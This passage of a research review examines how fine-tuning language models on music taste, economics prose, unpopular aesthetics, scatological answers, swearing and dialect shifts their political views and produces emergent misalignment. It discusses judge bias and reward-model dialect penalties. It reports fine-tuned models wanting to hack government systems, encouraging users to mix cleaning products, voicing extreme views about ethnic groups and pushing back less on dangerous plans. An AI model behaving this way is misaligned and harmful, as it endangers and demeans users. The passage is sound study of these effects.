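The models also became less coherent, and their ratings were so unstable that they hardly count as values. Terry took their most surprising ratings and had them explain each one 50 times. After giving gay marriage a 1, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes replied that it should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal model was even less coherent. One of its explanations for a 9 on abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

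The format of the data may have caused some of the spread. When one question has 98 different answers and each appears once, a model minimises its loss by giving each answer a probability of about 1/98. Training therefore pushes the model towards uncertainty, which could have carried over to the ratings.

### Economics answers and views on crime

Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 much richer material. These are their main datasets:

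| Dataset | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Econ-Right, Econ-Left, Econ-Balanced | 200 each | The same economics questions, answered in academic prose |
| Econ-Right-Applied, Econ-Left-Applied | 62 each | Business and finance advice |
| Music-Right, Music-Left | 100 each | Chat about songs, artists and musical memories |
| Music-Classical, Music-Popular | 150 each | Snobbish or open-minded views on what makes music good |
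| HR-DEI-Focus | 50 | Workplace advice that emphasises diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Food-Scientist, Food-Scientish, Food-Pseudo | 100 each | Food-safety advice that is scientific, accurate but written like a wellness magazine, or false |

One economics question is about the best tax base. The Econ-Right answer favours taxing consumption at low rates, and the Econ-Left answer favours taxing wealth and capital income. Both appeal to empirical research, and an economist could defend either.

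The researchers then asked about ten subjects outside economics. A judge model scored each answer's political lean from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative shift is a move to the right. On average, Econ-Right moved by −0.19 and Econ-Left by +0.17, each nearly a fifth of the whole scale. Here are five of the ten subjects:

| Subject | Econ-Right | Econ-Left | Econ-Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
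| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The more practical datasets had nearly as much effect. The applied finance models moved by −0.14 and +0.13. Training on fifty answers about hiring, office attendance and similar matters moved the HR model by +0.15, which Graham and colleagues report as about 90% of the Econ-Left shift. However, the paper's detailed results for Econ-Left average +0.19, which would make the share just under 80%.

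The HR dataset is a weak test of hidden associations, however, because much of it is openly political. One answer calls using a colleague's correct pronouns a baseline expectation of respect. Few readers would be surprised that a model trained on such answers also moved left on criminal justice. The finance advice is a better test, since a company could easily use similar text without thinking of it as political.

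### Why balanced answers moved right

Econ-Balanced moved to the right on all ten subjects, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that "balanced" economics still has right-coded implications relative to the original model. But the model may have learned only to be more even-handed, which would also look like a move to the right because GPT-4.1 starts slightly left of centre. On economics questions kept out of the training data, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 and Econ-Balanced scored 0.50.

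Tone seems to matter too. The researchers rewrote the economics answers in the friendly style of ChatGPT, keeping the questions and the content. The rewritten balanced data moved the model by less than 0.02. The average rightward shift from Econ-Right fell from 0.20 to 0.13, and on criminal justice it fell from 0.32 to 0.11. The leftward shift from Econ-Left shrank less, from 0.19 to 0.16. Part of the rightward shift apparently came from the dry academic prose, perhaps because such prose in the pretraining text is typical of economists who argue from efficiency.

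Shared concepts alone don't easily explain this. The rewritten answers cover the same taxes and incentives and reach the same conclusions, so the concepts should have much the same effect. The result fits better with the idea that the model infers who is speaking, because an answer in ChatGPT's usual voice is weaker evidence that the speaker is someone other than ChatGPT.

### Country fans and music professors

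The music data are closer to the recurring example in this subject. Asked to choose between country music and hip-hop, neither speaker mentions a party or a policy. The Music-Right speaker picks country every time because its storytelling and melodies feel real, and the Music-Left speaker picks hip-hop as the most inventive genre of the last fifty years.

Music-Right nevertheless moved by −0.30 on criminal justice, −0.31 on the environment and −0.32 on education. Music-Left moved the other way on all three. These shifts are about as large as those from training on economics, although the music training used half as many examples and much shorter answers.

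Some of the answers express more than taste. The Music-Right speaker recommends Johnny Cash and Willie Nelson for children, along with lyrics that "aren't filthy". The remark about lyrics is a small moral judgement of a kind people associate with conservatives. A stricter test would remove every such remark and keep only the songs.

The next table splits each pair's shifts into the common part, which either dataset produces, and the opposed part. The figures average the ten subjects in the paper's detailed results:

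| Pair of datasets | Right-coded | Left-coded | Common part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | −0.20 | +0.19 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Economics, assistant tone | −0.13 | +0.16 | +0.02 | 0.14 |
| Music-Right and Music-Left | −0.22 | +0.15 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Music-Classical and Music-Popular | −0.03 | +0.16 | +0.06 | 0.09 |

For economics, and for country music versus pop, indie and hip-hop, nearly all of the shift depends on which side the model learned from, which loosening can't explain. Terry's two models instead had a large shift in common and little or no shift in opposite directions.

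The results for classical taste were less consistent. Music-Classical moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08) and on politics outside the West (+0.10). Graham and colleagues attribute the leftward shifts to the persona, since a snobbish music professor's views don't consistently match right-wing politics. Such a professor might well be stuffy about manners and worried about the climate. If highbrow taste were simply linked to conservatism, views on the environment should have moved right too.

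### Extreme answers

Some answers were worse than the average shifts indicate. The researchers collected 20 answers to each of eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" A judge labelled 51% of Music-Right's answers as extreme, along with 28% of Econ-Right's, 6% of Music-Left's and 1% of Econ-Left's. The original model and Econ-Balanced gave none. The researchers read the flagged answers and largely agreed with the labels.

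Music-Right responded to a neutral question about Asian people with an extreme opinion in all 20 attempts, which few country fans would do. If the model inferred a speaker, that speaker seems to be a caricature. This fits earlier findings that models exaggerate differences between groups of people.

When the models are asked leading questions, some of the extremity in their answers seems to come from fine-tuning on confident academic prose, whichever side it takes. On 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, Econ-Right scored 0.28 for extremity, compared with 0.09 for the original model, but Econ-Balanced also scored 0.28. Econ-Right also became more extreme on the left-wing prompts, where its score rose from 0.11 to 0.31.

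### Checks on the measurements

The judge in these experiments was GPT-4.1, the same model that the researchers had fine-tuned. To avoid relying on it, they also used OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center. They compared each model's answer probabilities with the answers of real Democrats and Republicans:

closeness to a group = 1 − average distance between the model's answers and the group's.

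Subtracting closeness to Republicans from closeness to Democrats gives a partisan score, which is positive for a model that leans Democratic.

| Model | Closeness to Democrats | Closeness to Republicans | Partisan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.047 |
| Econ-Right | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.008 |
| Econ-Left | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.072 |
| Music-Right | 0.619 | 0.677 | −0.058 |
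| Music-Left | 0.696 | 0.620 | +0.076 |

All the scores moved slightly in the expected direction. In the two middle columns, Econ-Right came closer to Republicans and stayed the same distance from Democrats. Music-Right moved 0.090 away from Democrats but only 0.015 closer to Republicans, so it did not become a typical Republican respondent. Both left-trained models mainly moved away from Republicans, and neither came closer to Democrats.

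The effect also varied by subject. The partisan scores of Music-Left and Music-Right differed by 0.46 on the 2020 survey about guns, but by only 0.03 on the survey about race in America. Yet Music-Right gave extreme answers to the open question about Black people 45% of the time. The model's apparent views on race therefore depend heavily on whether it writes freely or picks an option, so an audit that used only one format could reach the wrong conclusion.

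The same datasets had a weaker effect on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. The judge's scores moved by −0.04 for Econ-Right, +0.09 for Econ-Left, −0.04 for Music-Right and +0.02 for Music-Left. Econ-Balanced moved by −0.06, further right than Econ-Right. Results on individual subjects were erratic, and Music-Right moved left on criminal justice. The effect was much clearer in forced choices, where the original Gemma picked the left-coded option 39% of the time, Music-Right 12% and Music-Left 54%.

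The negative control consisted of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills. The political scores for these questions barely moved, so the judge wasn't simply rating every fine-tuned model as partisan. The food-safety models failed the same control. On a scale from rigorous to credulous, Food-Scientist moved by −0.27 and Food-Scientish by +0.27. The manner of those models' answers had changed on all topics, and the judge may have been scoring that change.

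There is some evidence that the change in tone affected how much the model pushes back on users. Food-Scientish was trained on accurate advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine. On 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, it scored 0.58 for pushing back, compared with 0.74 for the original model and 0.82 for Food-Scientist. The two fine-tuned models learned from equally accurate advice, so the difference between them probably comes from the tone.

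### Clockwise and starboard

One of the strangest results concerns physical directions. Graham and colleagues asked the economics models 160 questions such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, or which way to stir, with 50 runs of each. This is how often the models chose the option associated with the right:

| Option | Original | Econ-Right | Econ-Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (not left) | 44.5% | 49.0% | 36.1% |
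| Clockwise (not counterclockwise) | 58.5% | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| Starboard (not port) | 46.8% | 58.0% | 46.1% |
| East (not west) | 50.0% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

The idea that the model infers a conservative speaker doesn't easily explain a preference for stirring coffee clockwise, because conservatives aren't known for doing that. A shared concept explains it better. The word "right" names both a political side and a direction, and starboard is the right-hand side of a ship. Training on right-wing economics could strengthen whatever the model uses to represent "right" in general.

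The models' preference for east did not change, even though east is on the right of most maps, so Graham and colleagues suggest that the effect may be shallow. The effect also didn't carry over clearly to Gemma, where scores on a related set of questions changed by at most 0.024 and Econ-Right's score did not change. Still, this is the best evidence in the study that a link between words can transmit some of the effect of fine-tuning, even without a plausible speaker behind it.

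Openly political training provides more direct evidence for shared features. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on six topics, including race, crime and the economy, producing a left-leaning and a right-leaning version for each topic. They looked for neurons, the model's individual computing units, whose activity differed most between the two versions. About 4% of neurons stood out on all six topics, and the researchers called these *general political neurons*. Less than 1% were specific to one topic.

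The researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it wrote its answers. The original model's stance shifted to the right across the topics. Copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected the topic concerned. Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning, so that training could not change them, reduced the spread to other topics by about 20% on average.

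Different political topics share some neurons, and changing those neurons changes many opinions at once. But freezing the general neurons left about 80% of the spread, so most of it doesn't depend on them. The experiment also doesn't show whether the general neurons represent a concept the topics have in common or the speaker's political side. And because it starts from explicit opinions about race or crime, it doesn't show how training on a taste in music would affect those neurons.

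### From word associations to survey answers

Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang (2026), in *ALIGN*, trained models directly on cultural word associations rather than on tastes and opinions. Psychologists had collected the associations by showing native speakers a cue word and recording the first words that came to mind. For "red", Americans offered words like "danger" and "stop", while Chinese speakers offered words like "happiness" and "luck". Liu and colleagues intended the training to change the models' values, because they wanted models to reflect a culture's values better. Even so, their study tests the mechanism in premises 2 and 3 more directly than any other described here.

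One study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on American or Chinese word associations in two ways. The first trained the model to list the words people gave in response to a cue. The second used rewards to train it to rank those words by how often people gave them. The models then answered 221 questions from the World Values Survey, in English after American training and in Chinese after Chinese training.

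To compare a model's answer probabilities P with the survey's answers Q, the researchers used the *Jensen–Shannon distance*:

JSD = √(½ × D(P, M) + ½ × D(Q, M)),

where M is the average of P and Q, and D(P, M) is the sum of P × log(P ÷ M) over the options. The distance is 0 when the two sets of answers are identical. One question asks whether freedom or equality matters more. In China, 34% of respondents chose freedom. Qwen gave freedom 83% before training on Chinese associations, a distance of 0.36 with natural logarithms. Afterwards it gave freedom 33%, a distance of less than 0.01.

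On the 50 questions where Americans and Chinese differed most, training on Chinese associations raised the number of Chinese-leaning answers from 13 to 25 for Qwen and from 20 to 24 for Llama. Training on American associations had less effect. Llama's American-leaning answers rose from 31 to 36, but Qwen's fell from 30 to 26.

If the associations carried the values, models that learned the associations better should have moved further. They did not:

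| Model and culture | Training | Association score, before and after | Distance from the survey, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, US | Lists | 0.75 → 0.88 | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama, US | Ranking | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| Qwen, US | Lists | 0.63 → 0.76 | 0.39 → 0.36 |
| Qwen, US | Ranking | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.35 |
| Llama, China | Lists | 0.26 → 0.69 | 0.46 → 0.42 |
| Llama, China | Ranking | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
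| Qwen, China | Lists | 0.48 → 0.69 | 0.42 → 0.33 |
| Qwen, China | Ranking | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.37 |

The association score for lists is the share of a model's first five words that match people's most common ones. For ranking, it is the correlation between the model's order and people's. The two scores aren't comparable, but the pattern is still odd. Training on the Chinese lists raised Llama's association score a great deal but improved its survey answers only a little. Training on the Chinese ranking task barely raised its score, yet its survey answers improved more than any other model's. After training on the American lists, its associations became more American while its survey answers became less American.

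Part of the improvement could come from a loss of certainty. Llama gave a 97% probability to believing in heaven before training on the Chinese lists and 85% afterward. In the survey, 65% of Americans and 12% of Chinese respondents believed in it, so the trained model moved closer to both countries, as it would after almost any training that made it less certain. A loss of certainty alone can't explain Qwen's drop from 71% to 18%, because it would only move the answer toward 50%.

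Training on Chinese words might also have made the models more Chinese in manner generally, whatever the words were. Liu and colleagues report no control that would exclude this, such as training on the same words with the cues shuffled. The training data and the survey also overlap in topic. In the Chinese data, people's responses to "death" include "reincarnation" and "new life", and the survey asks about life after death, so for that question, at least, the model had learned something close to the answer.

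The Qwen results are good evidence that training on word associations can change a model's answers about values. They are weaker evidence that the associations caused the change, because the results lack the shuffled control and show little relation between the associations learned and the values changed.

### Neutral conversations

People's choices between two chatbot answers might also reflect their cultural background. *Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback*, a small study from Stanford, tested this with raters from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. The researchers removed conversations about values or controversial subjects and kept about 600 choices per country. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on each country's choices, making the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so.

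The four models then answered survey questions that people in each country had also answered. None showed a significant advantage in matching its own country's responses. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, including the models trained on Chilean and Mexican choices. The training did change the models' style slightly. The American model used more colons, and the British one used more question marks. A classifier that tried to tell the models' outputs apart was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

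This null result is weak evidence. The model is tiny by current standards, and the author calls the work preliminary. The forum LessWrong also rejected the post under its rule against work that relies heavily on language models.

One would expect this result from weak evidence about the speaker, though. Suppose a British rater is only 0.1% more likely than an American to make a given choice about hotel bookings. Then 600 such choices multiply the odds that the speaker is British by 1.001⁶⁰⁰, or about 1.8, which is a small change.

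The study was inspired by Anthropic research in which a model picked up another model's preference for an animal from lists of numbers. That effect wasn't reliable when the two models came from different base models, so the signal seems specific to a model rather than something human raters would leave behind.

### Why music moved politics predictably and sports teams did not

In 100 different conversations, the Music-Right speaker likes the same kind of song for the same kind of reason, and together the answers describe one person with a recognisable voice. Terry's data are team names without such a voice. They list 99 favourites, more than one person would have, so they look like a poll of many fans, who would disagree about politics. Even a single team is poor evidence of its supporter's views, since Atlanta and Houston are Southern cities that vote Democratic. If fine-tuning works by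 inferring a speaker, the music should have a clear political effect and the teams should not. The weaker effect of the assistant tone and the mixed politics of the music professor also fit this explanation.

Features shared between tastes and political views could produce the same contrast. A team's name involves a place and a sport, which have little to do with abortion or gay marriage. An answer about country music can involve tradition, family and authenticity, which also matter in political arguments. The direction words and the political neurons suggest that such overlaps have some effect. But the overlaps don't explain why the same economic content would move a model less when written in a friendlier tone.

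Loosening best explains the sports result, because both of Terry's models became more opinionated, less certain and less coherent, and neither took a side. Loosening probably also contributed to the GPT-4.1 results, where even training on balanced economics answers made the model more extreme when it was asked leading questions, but it can't explain why the models moved in opposite directions. A general signal of badness explains little here, because supporting Clemson isn't improper and the economics answers were respectable on both sides.

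The comparison is flawed because the studies used different models and different tests. On Gemma, the opposed part of the shift from country and pop music was 0.03 by the judge's scores, about a sixth of its size on GPT-4.1. An effect of 0.03 would be about a quarter of a point on Terry's scale from 0 to 9, which nine noisy questions could easily miss. But Gemma's forced choices showed a large gap between the two music models, so a less responsive model may not be the whole explanation.

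A fairer test would train one model on a hundred varied conversations with a devoted fan of a single Southern team, and another on the same conversations with a fan of a team from Boston or Seattle. A third model would train on conversations with someone equally passionate about vegetables. If the first two models diverged and the third stayed between them, this would suggest that Terry's null result had more to do with using lists of names than with sport itself.

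## Training on stigmatized tastes and language

People associate country music with a political side, but they associate some other tastes and ways of talking mostly with being crude, odd or low-class. If a model trained on harmless examples of these becomes hostile, the cause is probably an association between things people look down on and things they condemn. Most of the experiments are reported in short posts on the forum LessWrong, and some of the results are hard to interpret because the judge models may have the same bias being studied.

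### Unpopular tastes

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular preferences in areas such as art, music and architecture. Afterwards, 15.9% of its answers to the questions from the insecure-code experiment were misaligned. Woodruff got the idea from asking open questions about taste to models already misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating at tasks. Those models tended to choose things that most people dislike.

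To build the dataset, Woodruff picked some of these dislikes and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more. In each of about 5,000 examples, a user asks an open question about taste and the answer names something unpopular. Such an answer harms nobody and doesn't go against the user's wishes. Language models, rather than a survey of people, confirmed that the preferences were unpopular. This check is reasonable because the question is which things models associate with each other.

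Woodruff then varied the dataset to find out which feature mattered:

- *Popularity.* A control dataset had the same contexts and equally forceful answers, but the preferences were popular ones.
- *Length.* In a longer version, the answers also explained the preference.
- *Intensity.* The longer answers came in a strong and a mild form, each with popular and unpopular preferences, which made four more datasets.

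Fine-tuning on unpopular preferences caused emergent misalignment even when the answers were mild and explained at length. Fine-tuning on popular preferences caused notably less. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern.

Terry's sports experiment lacked a control like the popular-tastes dataset. The stigmatized and popular datasets both teach the model to voice preferences, so that can't explain the difference between their results. It may explain some of the misalignment that remained after training on popular tastes. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, commented on a later post that fine-tuning on benign data alone can produce 1 to 2% misaligned answers on these questions.

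Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and got a smaller effect. Of 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those (5.88%) were misaligned. Nearly a quarter of the answers were too incoherent to count, so misalignment was not the model's only problem. The replication had no popular control, and Gupta and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cause was a change of persona, an erosion of safety training or a loss of ability.

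### "Unpopular" or "evil"

The model may have learned to be malicious, or just to say things that most people dislike. The standard questions are bad at separating the two, because a plan to enslave humanity is both. A reader of Woodruff's post suggested using questions on which the popular answer is the worse one. Claude, asked for its own unpopular opinions, had replied that "follow your passion" is bad career advice. One can then ask the fine-tuned model whether to follow one's passion:

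| Answer | Popular | Good advice, according to Claude | If the model learned "unpopular" | If the model learned "evil" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, passion is what counts | Yes | No | Less likely | More likely |
| No, build useful skills first | No | Yes | More likely | Less likely |
| No, take the highest salary and spend it on yourself | No | No | More likely | More likely |

The reader expected the third answer, which would settle nothing. A forced choice between the first two would be more informative. It would be better to ask many such questions, since plenty of people would dispute Claude's view of careers. The reader proposed the test but did not run it on the fine-tuned model.

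Another reader wondered whether the model had picked up on provocation. Someone who names a despised band with a smirk wants a reaction, while someone who is embarrassed to name it probably just likes the band. The mild versions of Woodruff's dataset are slight evidence against this idea, although a mild answer isn't the same as an embarrassed one. The same reader suggested a sharper test that sets the conversation on a doom metal forum, where praise for funeral doom is normal and praise for Taylor Swift is provocative. If provocation is the cause, the Taylor Swift answers should do more damage than the funeral doom answers.

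All these readings are variants of the norm-breaking explanation, so a test for an association between ugly buildings and fraud might find none, even if both were linked to disapproval.

### Correct answers about excrement

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) describes an afternoon's experiment, prompted by a reader's joke that someone should test whether any old rubbish causes emergent misalignment. Claude wrote 200 correct answers with a scatological theme, such as suggesting that a farmer spread manure for a better crop or that a new cat owner buy a litter box. A second instance of Claude found nothing harmful in the answers.

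After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 nano, a very small OpenAI model, occasionally gave harmful answers to the eight main questions, much more often than the original model did. It said it wanted to hack into government systems, and it encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same training questions gave harmful answers less often.

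Bostock pointed out that the control is flawed because fine-tuning changed the scatological model more, and a larger change might do more damage whatever the subject. Fine-tuning lowers the *loss*, which is the average over all tokens of −ln(p), measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The loss on the scatological answers started at about 6 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻⁶, or 1 in 400. The loss on the ordinary answers started at about 3 nats, or 1 in 20. Both ended near 1 nat, so the loss fell by about 5 nats for the scatological answers and 2 for the ordinary ones.

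Unpopular tastes are presumably more surprising to a model than popular ones, so the same objection applies to Woodruff's control. But surprise alone doesn't seem to explain the misalignment. Another reader rewrote Bostock's answers in the language of mysticism, telling the new cat owner that "the litter box and the one who provides it are undivided awareness". The training loss started at about 7 nats, higher than with the original answers, yet the model became less misaligned than it had with those answers. Mystical talk is at least as odd as talk about manure, but people don't look down on it in the same way. This was an informal comparison on a tiny model, so it only suggests that reputation matters as well as oddity.

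Gupta and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 200 scatological answers. The trained model gave 1,039 coherent answers, of which 47 (4.52%) were misaligned. Another team had reported a similar rate, 4.01%, after training on deliberately bad code.

### Swearing

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025), by the LessWrong user megasilverfist, changes the style of the training answers while trying to keep their content the same. Llama-3.1-8B described random Wikipedia topics, and a second model rewrote the descriptions with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then screened out rewrites that were hostile to the reader, insulted an ethnic group or added speculation, which left about 2,000 answers. A control model was trained on the original, polite answers.

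The judge gave the swearing model many low scores on the insecure-code questions, so megasilverfist read the 75 worst-rated answers. Only 10 were clearly malicious, and 2 were selfish without malice. The control had no malicious answers, so there was some real harm, but far less than one would expect from the judge's scores. The reviewer knew what the experiment was about, and the only check was by family members, who looked at 10 of the 75 decisions.

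All the answers might have come from a person who swears a lot. When the prompt offered the model one wish, one answer was a harmless request for the FBI's file on The Doors. Another, ugly in a recognisably human way, was a request for help finding a woman who had left, and it described her in degrading terms. Neither resembles the insecure-code model's plans to enslave humanity, which is further evidence against a single signal of badness.

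*There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, a follow-up by the same author, compared the directions inside several misaligned models and found distinct clusters. Most of those results come from a single training run per dataset, so they are only suggestive.

Training on swearing may also have changed the model's political views. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the swearing model often proposed policies well to the left of mainstream debate, such as a global minimum wage, a near-total ban on fossil fuels and extreme redistribution of wealth. The post doesn't report how often it did so or compare its answers with the polite control's. If the effect is real, training on swearing changed opinions unrelated to the training topics, as training on musical taste did in the experiments of Graham and colleagues. This would be easier to explain if the model inferred a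 kind of person who swears than if it took swearing as a sign of badness, because supporting a global minimum wage isn't bad.

### When the judge shares the association

The first judge in the swearing experiment gave 10 out of 100 to a cheerful, foul-mouthed description of the Svalbard seed vault written for a bored user. The author switched to another judge model and told it that profanity was acceptable. On answers from the training data, the new judge was still biased, though apparently less so. The wish for the FBI file scored 0.

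This measurement error can favor the predicted result, because the judge was trained on much the same kind of text as the model it scores. If both associate swearing with malice, training the model to swear may make it slightly more malicious, and the judge will also overrate its malice because of the swearing. The researcher then finds the predicted spillover, but some or all of it comes from the judge's error.

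Let t be the true share of misaligned answers, h the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = t × h + (1 − t) × f.

Here is an invented case in which the judge wrongly flags 8% of harmless answers with swearing, but only 0.5% of polite ones:

| Model | t | h | f | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite control | 0% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
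| Swearing model | 1% | 90% | 8% | 8.8% |

The true difference is 1 percentage point, but the measured difference is 8.3. Using more answers or more questions won't reduce this error, because f stays the same. A researcher can estimate f by giving the judge answers that are known to be harmless and written in the trained style, and the training data are a convenient source of these.

Changing the judge also changes the result for the other datasets in this section. Gupta and colleagues had two OpenAI models score the same answers from their Llama models. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30, or in a second count if it was 30 or below:

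| Training data | Judge | Below 30 | 30 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | 3.72% | 9.62% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | 8.02% | 12.87% |
| Scatological answers | GPT-4o mini | 3.15% | 6.78% |
| Scatological answers | GPT-5 mini | 5.18% | 7.18% |

Judges tend to give round scores, so many answers score exactly 30. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, removes this problem but not the difference between judges. This method produced the rates of 5.88% and 4.52% above. The usual instructions may also add to the bias, since they include a warning that the model "might be harmful for humans" and a requirement that the judge miss no harmful case.

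None of this invalidates Woodruff's result. A judge that penalizes bad taste could inflate the 15.9%, but only through answers that show such taste. Bad taste might show when the model chooses guests for a dinner party, and is less likely to when it gives advice on making money. Someone would have to read the answers, as megasilverfist did, to know whether taste affected the scores.

Asking the judge more specific questions should help. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including discrimination, deception and flattery. A judge that has to decide whether an answer relies on a stereotype should be less likely to mark it down for swearing. The benchmark uses two judges from different companies, which protects against an association only if one of them lacks it. Most of its datasets have a control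 with the same prompts and well-behaved answers. For a dataset about swearing, the control answers would be polite, so the bias towards polite answers would remain.

The benchmark also caught changes that the usual questions missed. Averaged over eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight main questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the benchmark's scale:

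Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

A value of 0.18 means the model moved 18% of the way from its original rate to the worst possible rate. The usual method can overstate spillover when the trained style is crude, and miss it when the model subtly changes how it treats groups of people. Domingues and colleagues included the aesthetic and scatological datasets in their collection but left them out of the main comparison, so no such profiles exist yet for stigmatised tastes.

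### Numbers with a bad reputation

The number-sequence dataset from the insecure-code study looks like a purer case of cultural association. Each prompt asks the model to continue a list of numbers, and the answers contain only numbers, often ones such as 666. Among the datasets that Betley and colleagues compared, only this one and the insecure code caused emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that the sinister meaning of 666 spread to the model's other answers.

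But the model that wrote the numbers had instructions to be evil, and the ordinary numbers it chose, or their order, may also carry traces of that. The evil numbers could work like the meaningless number lists that passed on a model's favourite animal in Anthropic's research, and the 666s might not be what changed the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

Separating the two would take four datasets:

| | Notorious numbers included | Notorious numbers removed |
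|---|---|---|
| Evil generator | The original dataset | Misalignment here would point to hidden traces |
| Neutral generator | Misalignment here would point to cultural meaning | Should have no effect |

An easier check is to train a model from a different family. Hidden traces didn't transfer reliably between different base models, whereas 666 has similar associations in all of them. Hidden traces are a less likely explanation for the aesthetic dataset's effect, because Claude extended the list of tastes without being told to be evil, and the effect appeared in GPT-4.1, Qwen and Llama.

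The effect of the numbers is also narrow. Domingues and colleagues class the dataset as one that needs a trigger, because the effect appears only when a test question resembles the training prompts, which open with a short list of numbers and ask for more in a fixed format. A user who asks an ordinary question about money or marriage would probably notice nothing.

### Prejudice against a dialect

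It is harder to give up a dialect than to avoid swearing or talking about manure, and prejudice against a dialect affects everyone who grew up speaking it. Most research on dialect prejudice in language models concerns African American English.

Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King (2024) studied dialect prejudice in language models using the *matched guise technique*, a method from linguistics. In the classic version, one bilingual speaker reads the same text in French and in English, and listeners describe the speaker, so any difference in the descriptions must come from the language. The researchers gave language models the same content in African American English or standard American English, followed by words such as "He tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to various traits.

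They uncovered the models' decades-old covert stereotypes this way. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024) reports that the models were more likely to give speakers of the dialect low-prestige jobs, convict them of a crime and sentence them to death for murder. Larger models showed less overt but more covert racism. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and all are now old.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models again linked African American English with more negative traits when tested on tweets with the same meaning in both dialects. The bias was much worse when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Fine-tuning for fairness reduced the average gap on single tweets, but the improvement didn't hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons. An audit that shows the model one text at a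 time would miss some of this bias.

*Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025) tests whether a model answers requests differently depending on the user's dialect. Qwen2.5-14B had nearly identical alignment scores for both dialects. That doesn't contradict the other studies, since a model can give someone decent advice and still guess that they have a menial job. GPT-5.1 translated the prompts into dialect, and the imitation was weak. One prompt includes "grab somethin' for myself", which could be casual speech from almost anywhere. In a further experiment, the paper shows that training can make a model misbehave mainly when a request is in one dialect. In all these experiments, the dialect was in the requests, and the trained answers were in standard English.

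### Reward models that mark it down

Preference training could strengthen the association. Developers often train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers as people would, and then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers in a dialect, the language model learns to avoid that dialect.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The study used a program to translate the prompts and answers into African American English, then checked how often the models still scored the better answer higher. All 17 did worse on the translated text, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal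 above an answer that supplied a PIN. In the translated version, it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

All 17 also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than its translation into the dialect. But in an earlier check, people had rated the translation program's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model may mark down any odd English. Mire and colleagues therefore also used 2,365 texts that people had written in the dialect, with human translations into mainstream English. On these, 6 reward models significantly preferred mainstream English, 9 preferred the dialect and 2 showed no clear difference. But reward models normally expect a prompt, and these texts had none, so neither test is decisive.

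A small penalty can have a large effect, because training amplifies it. In the standard method, the ideal result of training is

new odds = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₂) ÷ β),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose that a model starts out replying in the dialect once for every four replies in mainstream English, that the dialect costs 0.2 points, and that β is 0.1. The odds shrink by a factor of e², or 7.4, from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 30. (These figures are invented.) Mire and colleagues did find that reward models favour mainstream replies even when the user writes in the dialect.

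That would change only the model's wording. Its values would also change if it came to judge the dialect's speakers more harshly because training had given low scores both to their way of writing and to rude, false and dangerous answers. This is plausible, but *Rejected Dialects* tests only reward models, not language models trained with them.

### Fine-tuning on the dialect itself

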